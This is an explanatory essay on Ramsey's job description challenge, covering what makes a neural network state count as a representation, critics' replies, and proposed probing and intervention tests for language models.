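# Ramsey's job description challenge and the word "representation" in neural network interpretability

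## Ramsey's argument in 2007: what a representation has to do

Scientists who study brains and artificial neural networks routinely say that states inside these systems represent things such as edges, faces and dogs. In *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher William Ramsey (2007) asked what such a state has to do to count as a representation. The job description challenge is the demand for an answer to this question, and Ramsey came to think that most of the states in question do not qualify. He was writing about the psychology and neuroscience of the time, but the same question now applies to interpretability, whose researchers study how trained networks work and describe their findings largely in terms of representation.

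A network that sorts photographs consists of units arranged in layers, and each unit produces a number, its activation, for each photograph. One unit's activation might be high for pictures of dogs and close to zero for nearly everything else. Researchers who find such a unit will usually say it represents dogs, or that they have found a dog feature. (They sometimes use "feature" for a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog, and sometimes for the part of the network that responds to it.) Philosophers would call the activation the vehicle, meaning the physical or computational state that does the representing, and dogs the content, meaning what the state is about.

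Saying that a unit represents dogs claims more than saying that it fires for dogs. Suppose a photograph of a wolf activates the unit. Under the plain description, we can say only that the unit fires for dogs and for some wolves. If the unit represents dogs, we can also say that the network has made a mistake, which explains the wrong label at the output. To make that claim, a researcher needs some reason beyond the correlation to think that the network uses the activation as a stand-in for dogs.

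### The challenge and its neighbours

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book, Ramsey (2007) asks for an account of "what it is for something to function as a representation in a physical system". The account must use computational, mechanical or causal terms and show that a state's content is somehow relevant to what the state does. He does not define "relevant" precisely because, on several theories, content has no causal power of its own.

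Ramsey illustrates the challenge with a biologist who posits a pump. When someone asks how the structure pumps, the biologist can say only that it absorbs a chemical compound. That describes a sponge, because a pump moves material from one place to another. Morgan (2013) makes the same point with kidneys in *Representations gone mental*. A physiologist can explain how kidneys filter blood, but the explanation gives no reason to call the filtering representational.

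The useful question is whether describing a system in representational terms explains something that we would otherwise miss. Asking only whether we can or must describe it that way is too easy. We can describe anything in representational terms, and Ramsey observes that even a rock can be said to act on the belief that it needs to sit very still. We also never have to, since we can describe any system in physical terms without mentioning content.

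The challenge is also easy to confuse with an older philosophical project. In the late twentieth century, philosophers tried to explain, in terms a natural scientist could accept, what gives a mental state its particular content, such as why a state is about dogs and not fur. Some appealed to lawful dependence between the state and the world, others to evolutionary function. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) distinguishes the question of what makes a state function as a representation from the question of what gives a representation its content. A theory of content addresses the second question and takes for granted that the state is a representation.

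A compass illustrates the difference between having content and functioning as a representation. The needle has its content because its position depends on magnetic north. Someone could understand that dependence fully without knowing that walkers read the needle to find their way, and this use is what makes the compass a representational device. Ramsey considers the question of function much more pressing for working scientists than the question of content. Psychologists need to show how a state serves as a representation to have a representational theory at all, but they can leave it to philosophers to work out where the state's content comes from.

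Philosophers who treat the two questions as one can reach strange conclusions. Ruth Millikan held that the flow of adrenaline represents situations that call for strenuous activity, because its function is to ready the body for them. As Morgan remarks, it is hard to see why readying the body is any more representational than filtering blood.

Ward draws two constraints on a good answer to the job description challenge from Ramsey's discussion. The "Pre-Theoretic Constraint" requires some link to the ordinary notion of representation, which covers beliefs, maps and road signs. Ramsey doubts that this notion has a definition, but some of its features are central. A representation is about something, it can misrepresent, and its content bears on what it causes.

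Ramsey argues that "representation", even as a technical term, must keep some link to the ordinary notion. He imagines a theorist with a representational theory of disease whose "representations" turn out to be viruses and bacteria. These explain a lot, but they do so as germs rather than by representing anything. Theorists who use the word are also entitled to certain explanations, above all that a failure resulted from a false representation, but only if their use keeps the link to the ordinary notion.

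Ward's other requirement, the "Goldilocks Constraint", rules out accounts of representation that are too strong or too weak. An account is too strong if it relies on an intelligent reader inside the head to interpret the representations, because that reader's intelligence would also need explaining. An account is too weak if nearly everything counts as a representation. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed in 1980 that X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. Ramsey points out that his digestion sometimes takes a cold beer as input and that what it does next depends on what else he has eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer designates his earlier meal.

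Ramsey looks at how a supposed representation operates, compares that with the ordinary notion of representation, and asks whether its job is recognisably representational. There is no formula for the right level, and he concedes that this takes a judgement call. A critic can therefore accept every fact he cites about a mechanism and still judge it differently.

### Sums and maps

Ramsey tests four notions of representation against the challenge. Two pass, and both belong to the classical computational theory of cognition, which holds that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules, much as in a conventional computer program.

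One kind of representation Ramsey discusses is the input-output representation, a state that serves as the input or output of a sub-task. Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, illustrates it with 23 × 57. A program may calculate 23 × 50 = 1150 and 23 × 7 = 161, then use an adder to combine them into 1311. The state that reaches the adder from the first multiplication has to stand for 1150. Otherwise, the adder would only be manipulating marks, and we would no longer understand how that helps to multiply. Tonneau notes that Ramsey later wavers over whether such states really play a representational role or merely seem to.

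He has no such doubts about structural representations. These are states that serve as a map or model because the relations among them mirror relations in the thing they model. Suppose a delivery robot has to get from a depot to a market. It stores a table of distances: depot to bridge 4, bridge to market 3, depot to mill 2, mill to market 6. It adds up each route, gets 7 by the bridge and 8 by the mill, and takes the bridge route.

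The table works as a map. Each entry corresponds to its own stretch of road, and entries are connected where the roads are. Adding entries matches adding lengths, so a + b is less than c + d exactly when the roads for a and b are together shorter than the roads for c and d. Philosophers call a correspondence that preserves relations in this way an isomorphism.

To explain why the robot makes good time, we have to mention that the entries in its table stand for distances and that they are correct. Describing its adding circuit is not enough. The same kind of explanation applies when the robot fails. If a flood has washed away the bridge and nobody has updated the table, the robot drives to the river and stops because its map is wrong.

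Resemblance alone does not make something a representation. Driftwood on an empty beach may happen to trace the way to a nearby lake, but Ramsey denies that it represents anything until someone uses it as a map. A structural representation needs a user too, though the user can be a mindless mechanism like the robot's adding circuit. Use also determines what the map represents. A rat's inner map may share its structure with any number of things, but in Tonneau's account of Ramsey's view, it represents the maze because that is what the rat is navigating.

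Ramsey compares two toy cars, neither of which understands anything, to show that representation doesn't require intelligence. *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?* (Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez, 2009) describes both cars, which get round the same curved, walled track. One has a rod sticking out at each front corner, and when a wall pushes a rod in, a motor turns the car away. The other has a rudder that steers the wheels as it runs along a groove with the same shape as the track. Ramsey holds that the groove stands in for the track, because the car succeeds by exploiting the match between the two shapes, whereas the rod is only a switch. He draws this distinction because it is natural to describe the groove as a representation but contrived to describe the rod as one. This is again a judgement call, and the distinction depends heavily on it.

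### Receptors

The rods and the dog unit both illustrate what Ramsey calls the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably activates it. Neuroscientists rely on this notion when they say that cells in the visual cortex represent edges, as do connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, when they interpret a network's hidden units, the ones between input and output. The notion can apply even to a plant. Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, includes the Venus flytrap's prey-detecting mechanism among the cases Ramsey discusses. Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, argues that cognitive science gains nothing from the notion.

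The notion that reliable response is enough for representation is too broad. Ward illustrates Ramsey's worry with the immune system, which responds reliably to infections, though nobody supposes that it has the job of representing them. Under this notion, the claim that the mind works with representations would mean only that it has states that particular conditions trigger, a thesis Ramsey calls "remarkably boring".

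The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a remedy for this difficulty in 1988. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, gives it as two conditions. A state X represents Y if X depends lawfully on Y, and if X became part of the system's processing because of that dependence. The second condition gives X a function. Thunder depends on lightning but fails this condition, because no system came to use thunder for that reason. Training strengthened the dog unit's connections to the output "dog" because the unit's activity correlated with the presence of dogs, so by Dretske's standard it has a fair claim to represent them.

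Ramsey answers with the example of a gun's firing pin. The pin moves reliably when the trigger moves, and the designer put it there for that reason. It therefore meets both of Dretske's conditions, but it represents nothing, because it only passes a push from the trigger to the cartridge. Tonneau recounts another case, in which Ramsey plants a tree in his backyard for shade. The length of the shadow depends on the position of the sun, and he planted the tree because of that dependence, but he sits in the shadow and doesn't use it to tell the time.

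In each case, the causal dependence explains everything. Once we know that the trigger moves the pin and the pin strikes the cartridge, we learn nothing more from being told that the pin represents the trigger. The robot's table is different, because the robot's good time would look like luck without the claim that the table represents distances. Ramsey calls a state like the pin a relay switch or causal mediator. Such a state passes an effect from cause to outcome without functioning as a representation. Later critics have asked whether a conclusion about a gun also applies to a brain, where a receptor's response may feed into a much larger model of the world.

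In Ramsey's view, finer analysis of the activations does not settle whether hidden units serve as representations. Connectionists often group patterns of hidden activation by similarity and find that the clusters match meaningful categories. In a passage quoted by Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez, Ramsey objects that one can read the clusters as a representational scheme only after assuming that the hidden units serve as representations. The clustering shows how the units respond, but not what the network does with the response.

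### Tacit representation

In the last of the four notions, no particular state carries the content. A network's connection weights, the numbers that fix how strongly one unit affects another, contain no list of facts, but they dispose the network to give the right answers. Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 family-tree network learned some of the relationships in a family and could then supply others it had not been trained on. Connectionists say that such a network tacitly represents what it has learned.

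Grush (2008), in a review also titled *Representation Reconsidered*, explains how tacit representations parallel receptors. People count a receptor as a representation because certain things reliably cause it, and a tacit representation because it reliably causes certain things. Ramsey's objection to receptors also applies to tacit representations, since dispositions are everywhere. A vase is disposed to break under a hard blow, and a photocopier is disposed to collate pages, but it would be odd to say that the vase represents its own fragility when its disposition already explains why it breaks.

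Ramsey also has a worry specific to networks, which store everything they have learned in the same weights. He questions how one set of numbers can carry many distinct contents if nothing marks off the part that carries each. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez, who contest the point, report that he doubts whether the idea is fully intelligible.

### The eliminativist conclusion

Ramsey argues that classical theories use notions of representation that meet the job description challenge, while connectionism and much of neuroscience use notions that fail it. He concludes that what researchers in these latter fields call representations are really causal relays or dispositions. Sprevak calls this position partial eliminativism, the view that there are no mental representations across large parts of cognitive science, although scientists could drop the word and carry on much as before.

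To explain why researchers keep using the word "representation", Ramsey compares it to the celestial spheres. In Ptolemy's astronomy, a solid sphere held the stars in formation as they circled the earth. Copernicus had the earth rotate instead, so that sphere no longer had a function, but he kept it in his theory.

Cognitive science defined itself against behaviourism, which tried to explain what animals and people do without appeal to inner mental states, and it put inner representations in behaviourism's place. If the new inner states merely link stimulus to response, the field is drifting back towards behaviourism without noticing. Ramsey calls this a "revolution in reverse". Tonneau accepts the comparison only for one branch of behaviourism, that of theorists such as Clark Hull, who put chains of internal events between stimulus and response. Other behaviourists explained behaviour by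 the organism's past interactions with its environment, without such chains.

The most radical part of Ramsey's argument is conditional. Piccinini's blog post *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation* laid out the argument in ten steps, including the premise that connectionism is right and ending with eliminativism, the conclusion that the mental representations of everyday psychology do not exist. Ramsey replied in the comments that he endorsed no particular theory of cognitive architecture. He said that eliminativism follows if connectionist models of the sort he discussed are correct, and that a reader who finds eliminativism crazy may take that as a reason to reject the models. He added that he saw himself as defending representation against a "creeping deflationism" on which virtually everything has representations.

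Ramsey had small models in view. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez identify them as three-layer feedforward networks, in which activity runs one way from an input layer through a single hidden layer to the output. Their example is a network that distinguishes mines from rocks. Ramsey's references include the sonar classifier that Gorman and Sejnowski published in 1988 and a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. Researchers typically trained such networks by backpropagation, a procedure that adjusts each weight to reduce the error at the output.

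Ramsey also knew of exceptions. Rick Grush and Dan Ryder had each proposed that the brain contains working models of the body or the environment, without assuming a classical symbol system. He acknowledged that these theories rely on models but set them aside as too rare to alter the trend. His argument therefore allows for a neural network to contain a structural representation, but a researcher would have to show that the network has one and uses it.

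## Replies from philosophy and neuroscience, 2009 to 2021

Ramsey's case against connectionism depends on three claims: that receptors do not function as representations, that maps and models do, and that networks are full of receptors but contain hardly any maps. Critics have attacked each of these claims.

Critics soon replied to Ramsey's claim about networks, and Morgan summarises their replies. Some returned to the clusters of hidden activation that Ramsey had discounted. The distances between the clusters tend to match the similarities between the things a network classifies, so together they look something like a map. Oron Shagrir found a clearer example in models of eye movement. The brain has to keep track of where the eyes are pointing to hold them still. In these models, a recurrent network, whose activity feeds back into itself, can settle at any point along a line of stable states,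 and each point corresponds to an eye position. Ramsey had treated map-like networks as rare exceptions, but Morgan points out that neuroscientists use models of this type very widely.

If these critics are right, Ramsey's conclusion about networks is too broad, but his standard for representation still stands. Other critics challenged the standard itself.

### Receptors that do more than relay

Sprevak agrees with Ramsey that a state is not a representation just because it responds reliably to something. But he argues that receptors in brains and networks may still be representations, because the rest of the system may give them a representational role. Ramsey says that we need inner models to explain why an agent's reasoning about the world succeeds. Sprevak argues that neuroscientists explain success in the same way. On this account, people are good at judging where edges are because activity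 in their visual cortex stands in for edges, as part of a wider model of the scene.

On this view, Ramsey went wrong by assuming that a stand-in must mirror the structure of what it stands in for. Mirroring is one theory of where content comes from, and it has well-known problems. A town mirrors its map as much as the map mirrors the town, but the town does not represent the map. Sprevak adds that the letters in his car registration share a structure with the letters in his dog's name, though neither represents the other. A crude map of the UK can also represent the UK without matching its structure. If content can have another source, that source might be reliable response.

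Morgan finds a related gap in Ramsey's example of the tree planted for shade. The example shows that someone can exploit a dependence without using it as a source of information, but it leaves open the possibility of doing both. For example, fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and help them avoid extreme heat, and the flies may also get information from these neurons about where the heat is.

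Ramsey began to answer this in his 2007 book. He holds that an oil light on a dashboard represents low oil only because a driver reads it. Without a driver, the light is just one more effect in a causal chain. A map is different because a mindless mechanism can use its structure, as the toy car uses its groove.

Sprevak shows that a receptor can also be a representation, but establishing that it is one still requires tracing what the system does with it. If the dog unit's only effect is to raise the score for the label "dog", Ramsey's description of it as a relay covers everything it does. If the network also used the unit to work out where a hidden tail must be, the unit would be contributing to something like Sprevak's wider model.

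### Scientific posits and organisms

Ramsey also assumes that scientists who speak of representation must keep some link to the ordinary notion. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, gives that link much less weight. He thinks scientists may stipulate which relation they mean and then see how well it helps them model behaviour. He admits that a word can move only so far from its old meaning, but expects scientists to negotiate the limits as their research proceeds.

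Rupert builds on Dretske's idea that learning can make content matter. A farmhand might have an inner unit that responds to cows and occasionally, by mistake, to horses. When the unit becomes active, the farmhand fetches a milking stool. This helps with cows but not with horses, so cows strengthen the connection between the unit and fetching the stool. The unit's physical properties make the farmhand cross the barn, but its content explains why the unit leads to the stool and not to a saddle. Dretske calls this a structuring cause. Content likewise explains why the dog unit is connected to the label "dog".

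But a firing pin is also in the gun because of what it responds to, so Rupert proposes three conditions for a mental representation. The state must belong to a system whose workings explain intelligent behaviour. It must help guide behaviour concerning what it represents. Its role must also depend on distinctively cognitive processing; one of his examples is backpropagation.

In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin accepts that these conditions exclude the firing pin but objects that "distinctively cognitive" is too vague. Predictive coding, for example, began as a method of compressing data, and many theorists now consider it central to how the brain works. The condition is even less useful for artificial networks. Backpropagation shapes nearly every unit in nearly all of them, so the condition cannot distinguish the units that represent from those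 that don't.

Rupert's condition about behaviour is more useful. It requires the dog unit to help the network deal with dogs rather than fur, which a researcher could check with pictures of hairless dogs and fur coats. It also partly answers Ramsey's germ example, since it ties a state's role to what the state is about.

Akagi keeps the receptor notion but limits it to organisms. On this account, scientists say a state represents something if that thing reliably causes the state and the state belongs to a mechanism that produces an organism's behaviour. What counts as an organism depends on how someone sees the system, much as people can see the same drawing as a duck or a rabbit. Someone sees a system as an organism when they attribute goals and behaviour to it and believe that mechanisms inside the system produce the behaviour and that the behaviour serves the goals.

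It is easy to see a frog as having goals. Certain cells in a frog respond to both flies and moving pellets, but we say that they represent flies because frogs need to eat flies. Nobody says that a gun's firing pin represents the trigger, because it is hard to see a gun as having goals. Akagi's borderline case is Herbert, a robot that wandered around a laboratory at MIT collecting soda cans. The more seriously people take Herbert's goals, the more willing they are to say that it represents the cans.

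Artificial networks fit this account awkwardly. Akagi describes them as formal objects that researchers presume to be analogous to mechanisms in living things. That may be fair for a model of a frog's visual system, but interpretability researchers usually study networks for their own sake. Few people would attribute goals to a program that labels photographs. If an engineer installed the same program, unchanged, in a robot that rounds up stray dogs, many more would, and they would start to say that its dog unit represents dogs.

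Akagi could accept this result, because the account describes when scientists ascribe representations and leaves open whether the states are representations. So a researcher cannot use it to determine whether a particular activation functions as a representation.

### Are receptors and maps different?

Ramsey also judged that maps pass the test that receptors fail. Morgan argues that the two notions are the same once we spell them out.

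Morgan takes a precise account of structural representation from the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, whose theories Ramsey had cited as examples of it. According to Gallistel, one system represents another if its structure corresponds to the other's, if causal links between them maintain the correspondence, and if it guides behaviour towards the other system. The correspondence need only be a homomorphism, which preserves relations but, unlike an isomorphism, need not match elements one to one. For example, a map that shows each town as a single dot can still show which towns are north of others.

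The metal strip in a thermostat, which Ramsey would call a receptor, changes shape steadily as the room warms, so the order of its states matches the order of the temperatures. The temperature causes those states, and they control the heating, so the strip meets all of Gallistel's conditions. Some receptors have only two states, but Morgan considers this a difference of degree. An oil light makes fewer distinctions than a fuel gauge, but both are measuring instruments.

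Circadian clocks show how closely the notions of structural representation and receptor match. These clocks are chemical cycles of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the earth's rotation. They satisfy both Gallistel's account of structural representations and Dretske's account of receptors. A Somali cavefish that evolved in darkness has a leftover clock with a 47-hour cycle, which satisfies neither account. Plants have working clocks too, so Morgan concludes that structural representations may be genuine representations but are not distinctively mental.

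Ramsey had written that he would be "fairly unrestrictive" about what counts as a map, as long as it clearly helps to say that the system uses it as one. Morgan thinks that very simple correspondences meet this standard. Ramsey could repeat that a mindless mechanism can exploit a map but not an oil light. Morgan replies that this would assume the distinction in dispute.

In 2021, Facchin also argued that structural representations do not differ in function from some receptors, but he concluded that neither are representations. He chose the most demanding account of structural representation he could find, which comes from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski. On this account, a vehicle V is a structural representation of a target T for a system S if it meets four conditions:

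1. V and T have similar structures.
2. S exploits this similarity to guide its actions towards T.
3. V can do its job while cut off from T.
4. S can detect errors in V.

A road map meets all four. We can use it to plan a trip to a city we have never been near, and we find out it is wrong when we get lost following it.

It is harder to show that receptors exploit a similarity. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski had argued that they don't. If someone scrambled the thermostat's strip so that the hottest temperature no longer made it longest, the thermostat would still work as long as each length switched the heating correctly, so the order of the lengths makes no difference. Facchin replies that order in time always makes a difference. If the room goes from cold to warm to hot, the strip must go through the corresponding states in the same order, or the heating will go wrong.

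Facchin turns to robots for the remaining conditions. In one robot, small networks of receptor-like units compare what each sense receives with what the other senses lead the robot to expect, and the mismatch drives its motors. The robot learned to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze, although it had no causal contact with the reward at the start of each trial. Facchin argues that its receptors meet all four conditions.

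He then uses an imaginary smoke alarm to argue that the four conditions are not enough. Smoke reaches a sensor on the ceiling, which closes a switch and sets off the alarm. Fires in this building also produce heavy fumes, which linger near the floor after the fire is out. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the switch is closed and releases it slowly afterwards to keep the alarm ringing. A longer fire leaves more charge in the capacitor and more fumes on the floor, so the charge tracks the fumes even though they never reach the sensor.

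Facchin argues that the rise and fall of the charge must match that of the fumes, or the alarm will stop at the wrong time. The alarm therefore exploits a structural similarity between the charge and the fumes, and the capacitor is cut off from the fumes throughout. To let the alarm detect errors, the engineer adds a timer that silences it unless a heat sensor confirms the fire. The capacitor now meets all four conditions, yet it works just like a battery, and we can understand the whole device without mentioning representation.

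Morgan and Facchin share the premise that receptors and structural representations either both represent or both do not. They reach opposite conclusions because the premise does not settle which. Morgan grants that maps and models represent, and concludes that receptors do too. Facchin starts from the judgement that receptors do not represent, and concludes that maps and models do not either. Tonneau anticipated this conclusion when he wrote, in his review of Ramsey's book, that Ramsey's analysis casts doubt on every concept of internal representation.

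A better response is to reject the premise, because Facchin's argument about time does not show that receptors exploit a similarity. When the thermostat's strip goes through its states in the wrong order, it is in the wrong state at some moment, and that is enough to explain the fault. The thermostat never compares one state with another, whereas the delivery robot compares the entries in its table of distances. If we doubled every entry, each would be wrong, but the robot would compare 14 with 16 and still take the bridge, because its choice depends on the relations among the entries. A thermostat whose strip bent twice as far would switch the heating at the wrong temperatures.

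Facchin considers the objection that receptors succeed by indicating their targets, not by resembling them. He answers that indication is a case of structural similarity. Even if he is right, the robot and the thermostat still differ in whether anything uses the relations.

The capacitor fails on this point too, since the alarm only uses its charge as power. Facchin asks why adding a timer should turn the capacitor into a representation when the capacitor works exactly as before. A change in the surrounding system can matter even when the part itself works as before, as when a walker starts to read a compass. But adding the timer does not make the capacitor a representation, because the timer responds to heat and not to the capacitor's charge.

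Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had also suggested experimentally changing how accurate a state is to see whether the system's success changes with it. Facchin objects that a firing pin would pass this test, because a gun becomes less reliable as the pin follows the trigger less closely. He also notes that some beliefs help people because they are too optimistic, and these would fail the test although they are plainly representations. So if a researcher corrupts an activation and the network performs worse, that does not yet show that the activation represents anything.

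### Deep networks and the size of the visual world

Ramsey (2015), in *Must cognition be representational?*, argues that his opponents find representations everywhere because many researchers define cognition as the processing of representations. Under that definition, a theory without representations is not a theory of cognition, so theorists stretch the word to fit whatever their models contain. He complains that almost any state now counts as a representation if an input activates it and it affects later processing. He says the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", a theory he considers vacuous.

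Ramsey proposes defining cognitive science by what it explains, such as memory and perception, and leaving open whether the explanations involve representations. The claim that a network represents something would then be a hypothesis that could turn out false.

Poldrack, a neuroscientist at Stanford, argues in *The physics of representation* (2020) that the hypothesis must be true for any system that behaves intelligently. He makes his case using modern deep networks, which have many hidden layers, while the networks in Ramsey's examples usually had one.

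Poldrack begins with a greyscale photograph of his cat, Coco, wearing a hat. The picture has 1,434 × 1,076 = 1,542,984 pixels, and each pixel can take any of 256 shades. Each pixel multiplies the number of possible images by 256, so there are 256 to the power of 1,542,984 possible images of this size, a number with about 3.7 million digits.

No system could learn to recognise cats by memorising the right answer for each of these images. A lookup table would need at least one entry per image, and the networks Poldrack discusses have only tens of millions of adjustable numbers. Computer scientists call this rapid growth in the number of possible images the curse of dimensionality. Yet an image recogniser from 2019 labelled the photograph "cat" with 99.5% probability, though its training data almost certainly included no cat in a hat.

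Poldrack explains this success by inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a system to generalise in some ways and not others. Nearly all possible images look like static. Physics allows only a tiny fraction to arise from real scenes, and those images share a structure. Nearby points tend to be related, large things consist of smaller parts, and a picture of a cat still shows a cat if the cat moves three pixels to the left. Convolutional networks suit this structure because each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer before it, and successive layers combine small patterns into larger ones. During training, the network learns to map images into a much smaller space, where different pictures of the same thing end up close together.

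Poldrack concludes that a system is bound to fail without internal states that reflect the structure of the world, and he argues that such states meet Ramsey's job description. He concedes that responding reliably to something is not enough to represent it, since cells in the pancreas respond reliably to blood sugar and few philosophers would say that they represent it. He relies instead on the match between the layered structures of the network and the visual world, and on three other kinds of evidence.

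Networks trained only to recognise objects resemble the brain. Their early layers best predict activity in the early visual areas of monkeys, and their later layers best predict activity in the later areas. Neural states can also have their effects without their usual cause. Experimenters have made a mouse behave as though it saw something that was not there by stimulating its visual cortex. Networks can also make mistakes. Changing a picture of a panda in a way that people cannot see can make a network label it a gibbon, which is an error because the network's trainers set it the task of classifying objects correctly.

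The argument from dimensionality is a strong explanation of why successful networks must suit the world, but it does not show that they contain states that stand in for parts of the world. Very few possible wing shapes would keep a bird in the air, so a working wing must suit the laws of airflow, but it does not represent them. Similarly, much of a network's inductive bias lies in how its units connect. A convolutional network treats a cat in much the same way wherever it appears in a picture because it applies the same weights throughout, and no activation has to stand for the fact that cats can move. Ramsey would class this as tacit representation, which he had already rejected.

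The further evidence does not settle the matter either. If a monkey's visual neurons are only receptors, a network that resembles them may also contain only receptors. Artificial stimulation shows that a state causes behaviour, but not that it represents anything, since pushing a firing pin by hand would also fire the gun. An error at the output shows that the network failed at its task, as a smoke alarm does when steam sets it off, but it does not show that any state inside the network misrepresented the panda.

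Poldrack closes by defining representations as patterns of activity that have a systematic relationship to the structure of the world and play a causal role in behaviour. Successful networks certainly contain representations in this sense. But the definition is close to the usage Ramsey had complained about, and the bimetallic strip in a thermostat would satisfy it.

The most promising part of the case is the smaller space into which a network maps its images. The network maps a new picture of Coco near other pictures of cats and labels it correctly because of that position. It could be using the space as a map, if later layers draw on the relations between positions, or as a more elaborate receptor, in which each region simply triggers its own label. To tell which, an experimenter would have to change the relations among the activations and see whether the network then behaves as if the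 corresponding relations in the world had changed.

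## Tests proposed for language models, 2023 to 2025

By 2023, interpretability researchers could read and edit the activations of language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next word or symbol in a sequence. Duede (2023) warned in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that many attempts to interpret deep networks assume a richer kind of representation than anyone has established.

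Duede traces the confusion to two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a representation is an internal mechanism that affects behaviour or helps a system reach a goal. In the relational sense, it resembles or corresponds to its target, as a scale model corresponds to a bridge. Duede considers it trivial that networks have representations in the functional sense. But a firing pin also affects what a gun does, so it would be a representation in this sense too, which is the loose usage Ramsey had complained about. Ramsey requires much more for a state to function as a representation.

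Duede's own doubts are about the relational sense. He discusses a network that predicts how much heat a compound absorbs or releases as it forms. Its developers saw that first-layer activations grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, and concluded that the network had learned some chemistry. Duede replies that they had no independent reason to think any layer represented such things. Ramsey had made the same point about clusters of hidden activation.

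Duede concludes that we have no good general reason to believe that the parts of a network represent particular parts of the world. This conclusion still allows for evidence about individual networks, and the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Yetman have proposed ways to collect it.

### Probes and information

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a network in two at some layer. The earlier part turns each input into a list of activations, and the later part turns the activations into an output. She suggests that the activations represent a property of the inputs, relative to a task, if they meet three criteria:

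1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses this information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding takes these criteria from existing philosophy and treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a full definition. Her main contribution is explaining how to measure each one.

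She tests for information with a probe, a small model that predicts a property from the activations. To find out whether a layer carries information about dogs, a researcher runs labelled photographs through the network and records the layer's activations. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these records to predict whether the photograph contains a dog, and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well on the rest, the activations carry information about dogs.

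The kind of information in question is mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, or the average uncertainty about it. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Suppose half of the photographs contain a dog, so H(X) is 1 bit. A unit is either on or off, and it matches the presence of a dog 90% of the time, with errors equally likely both ways. Whichever state the unit is in, there is a 90% chance that it is right and a 10% chance that it is wrong, so:

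H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits

I(X,Y) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

A unit that is right nine times out of ten carries 0.53 bits, so it removes only about half of the uncertainty. A unit that was wrong nine times out of ten would carry the same amount, since anyone who knew this could reverse its output. The measure is also symmetrical, so the dogs carry just as much information about the unit. Carrying information is therefore not enough to make something a representation.

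Probes can also mislead, because a large enough probe can do the recognising itself. The raw pixels of a photograph carry information about dogs, for example, and such a probe could learn to find dogs in them. Harding wants the probe to be a plausible proxy for how the later layers read the activations. Researchers therefore tend to use the smallest probe that works, often a linear one, which can only add up weighted activations. They can also scramble the labels and retrain the probe. If it still does well on its training data, it is powerful enough to memorise, and its success with the real labels is weaker evidence.

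### Removing information and correcting it

A probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds. To show that, researchers need an intervention, in which they change or remove an activation and observe the effect on the output. Switching off a whole layer would disrupt nearly everything the network does, so Harding asks for an ablation that removes only the information in question.

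Call the activations h, the edit a and a probe's verdict g. The edit must make every plausible probe for the property less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

The intervention must also leave the results of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the network then does worse at its task in the way we would expect, it was using the information.

Harding uses a reviewer's example to show what it means for a model's performance to suffer in the expected way. A language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If the model uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. If the model instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its performance might suffer, but it would still be treating the subject as singular.

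In practice, researchers cannot build a probe for every other property, so they have to choose which ones to check. The same activations often carry information about many properties, and an edit aimed at one can damage another. One common method repeatedly trains linear probes and deletes the information they find. Harding points out that this may leave information that a non-linear probe could still find and may delete information about other properties. She accepts that real experiments only approximate her ideal and that the evidence for a representation comes in degrees.

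Her test for misrepresentation corrects information instead of removing it. She imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT treats "waltzes" as a verb, so the researcher edits the activations until the probes classify it as a noun, changing as little else as possible. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

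Poldrack's panda example points to a wrong answer. Harding's test improves on this by checking for a particular internal error and whether that error caused the wrong answer.

### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions that are together enough for representation. A state R in a system S represents a feature z, meaning here something in the input or the world, if:

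1. Information: R carries information about z.
2. Exploitability: S can exploit that information.
3. Behaviour: exploiting it enables S's robust behaviour concerning z.
4. Role: R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman's running example is a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, and a driver can exploit it by letting it guide the route, which is different from using it to mop up spilled milk. The driver's behaviour is robust if small changes in conditions do not upset it. The map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink, because the driver does nothing that concerns ink. (Herrmann and Levinstein set stricter criteria for the special case of belief.)

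Probes test the first two conditions and interventions test the others, so in practice Yetman's approach looks much like Harding's. Yetman and Harding disagree about whether representation should be relative to a task and whether it requires the possibility of misrepresentation.

Yetman objects that representation explains too little if we tie it to a task. A map of Toronto helps explain how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and how they get between any other two places in the city. If we could say only that the map represents the streets for the first trip, we would need a new explanation for every other trip.

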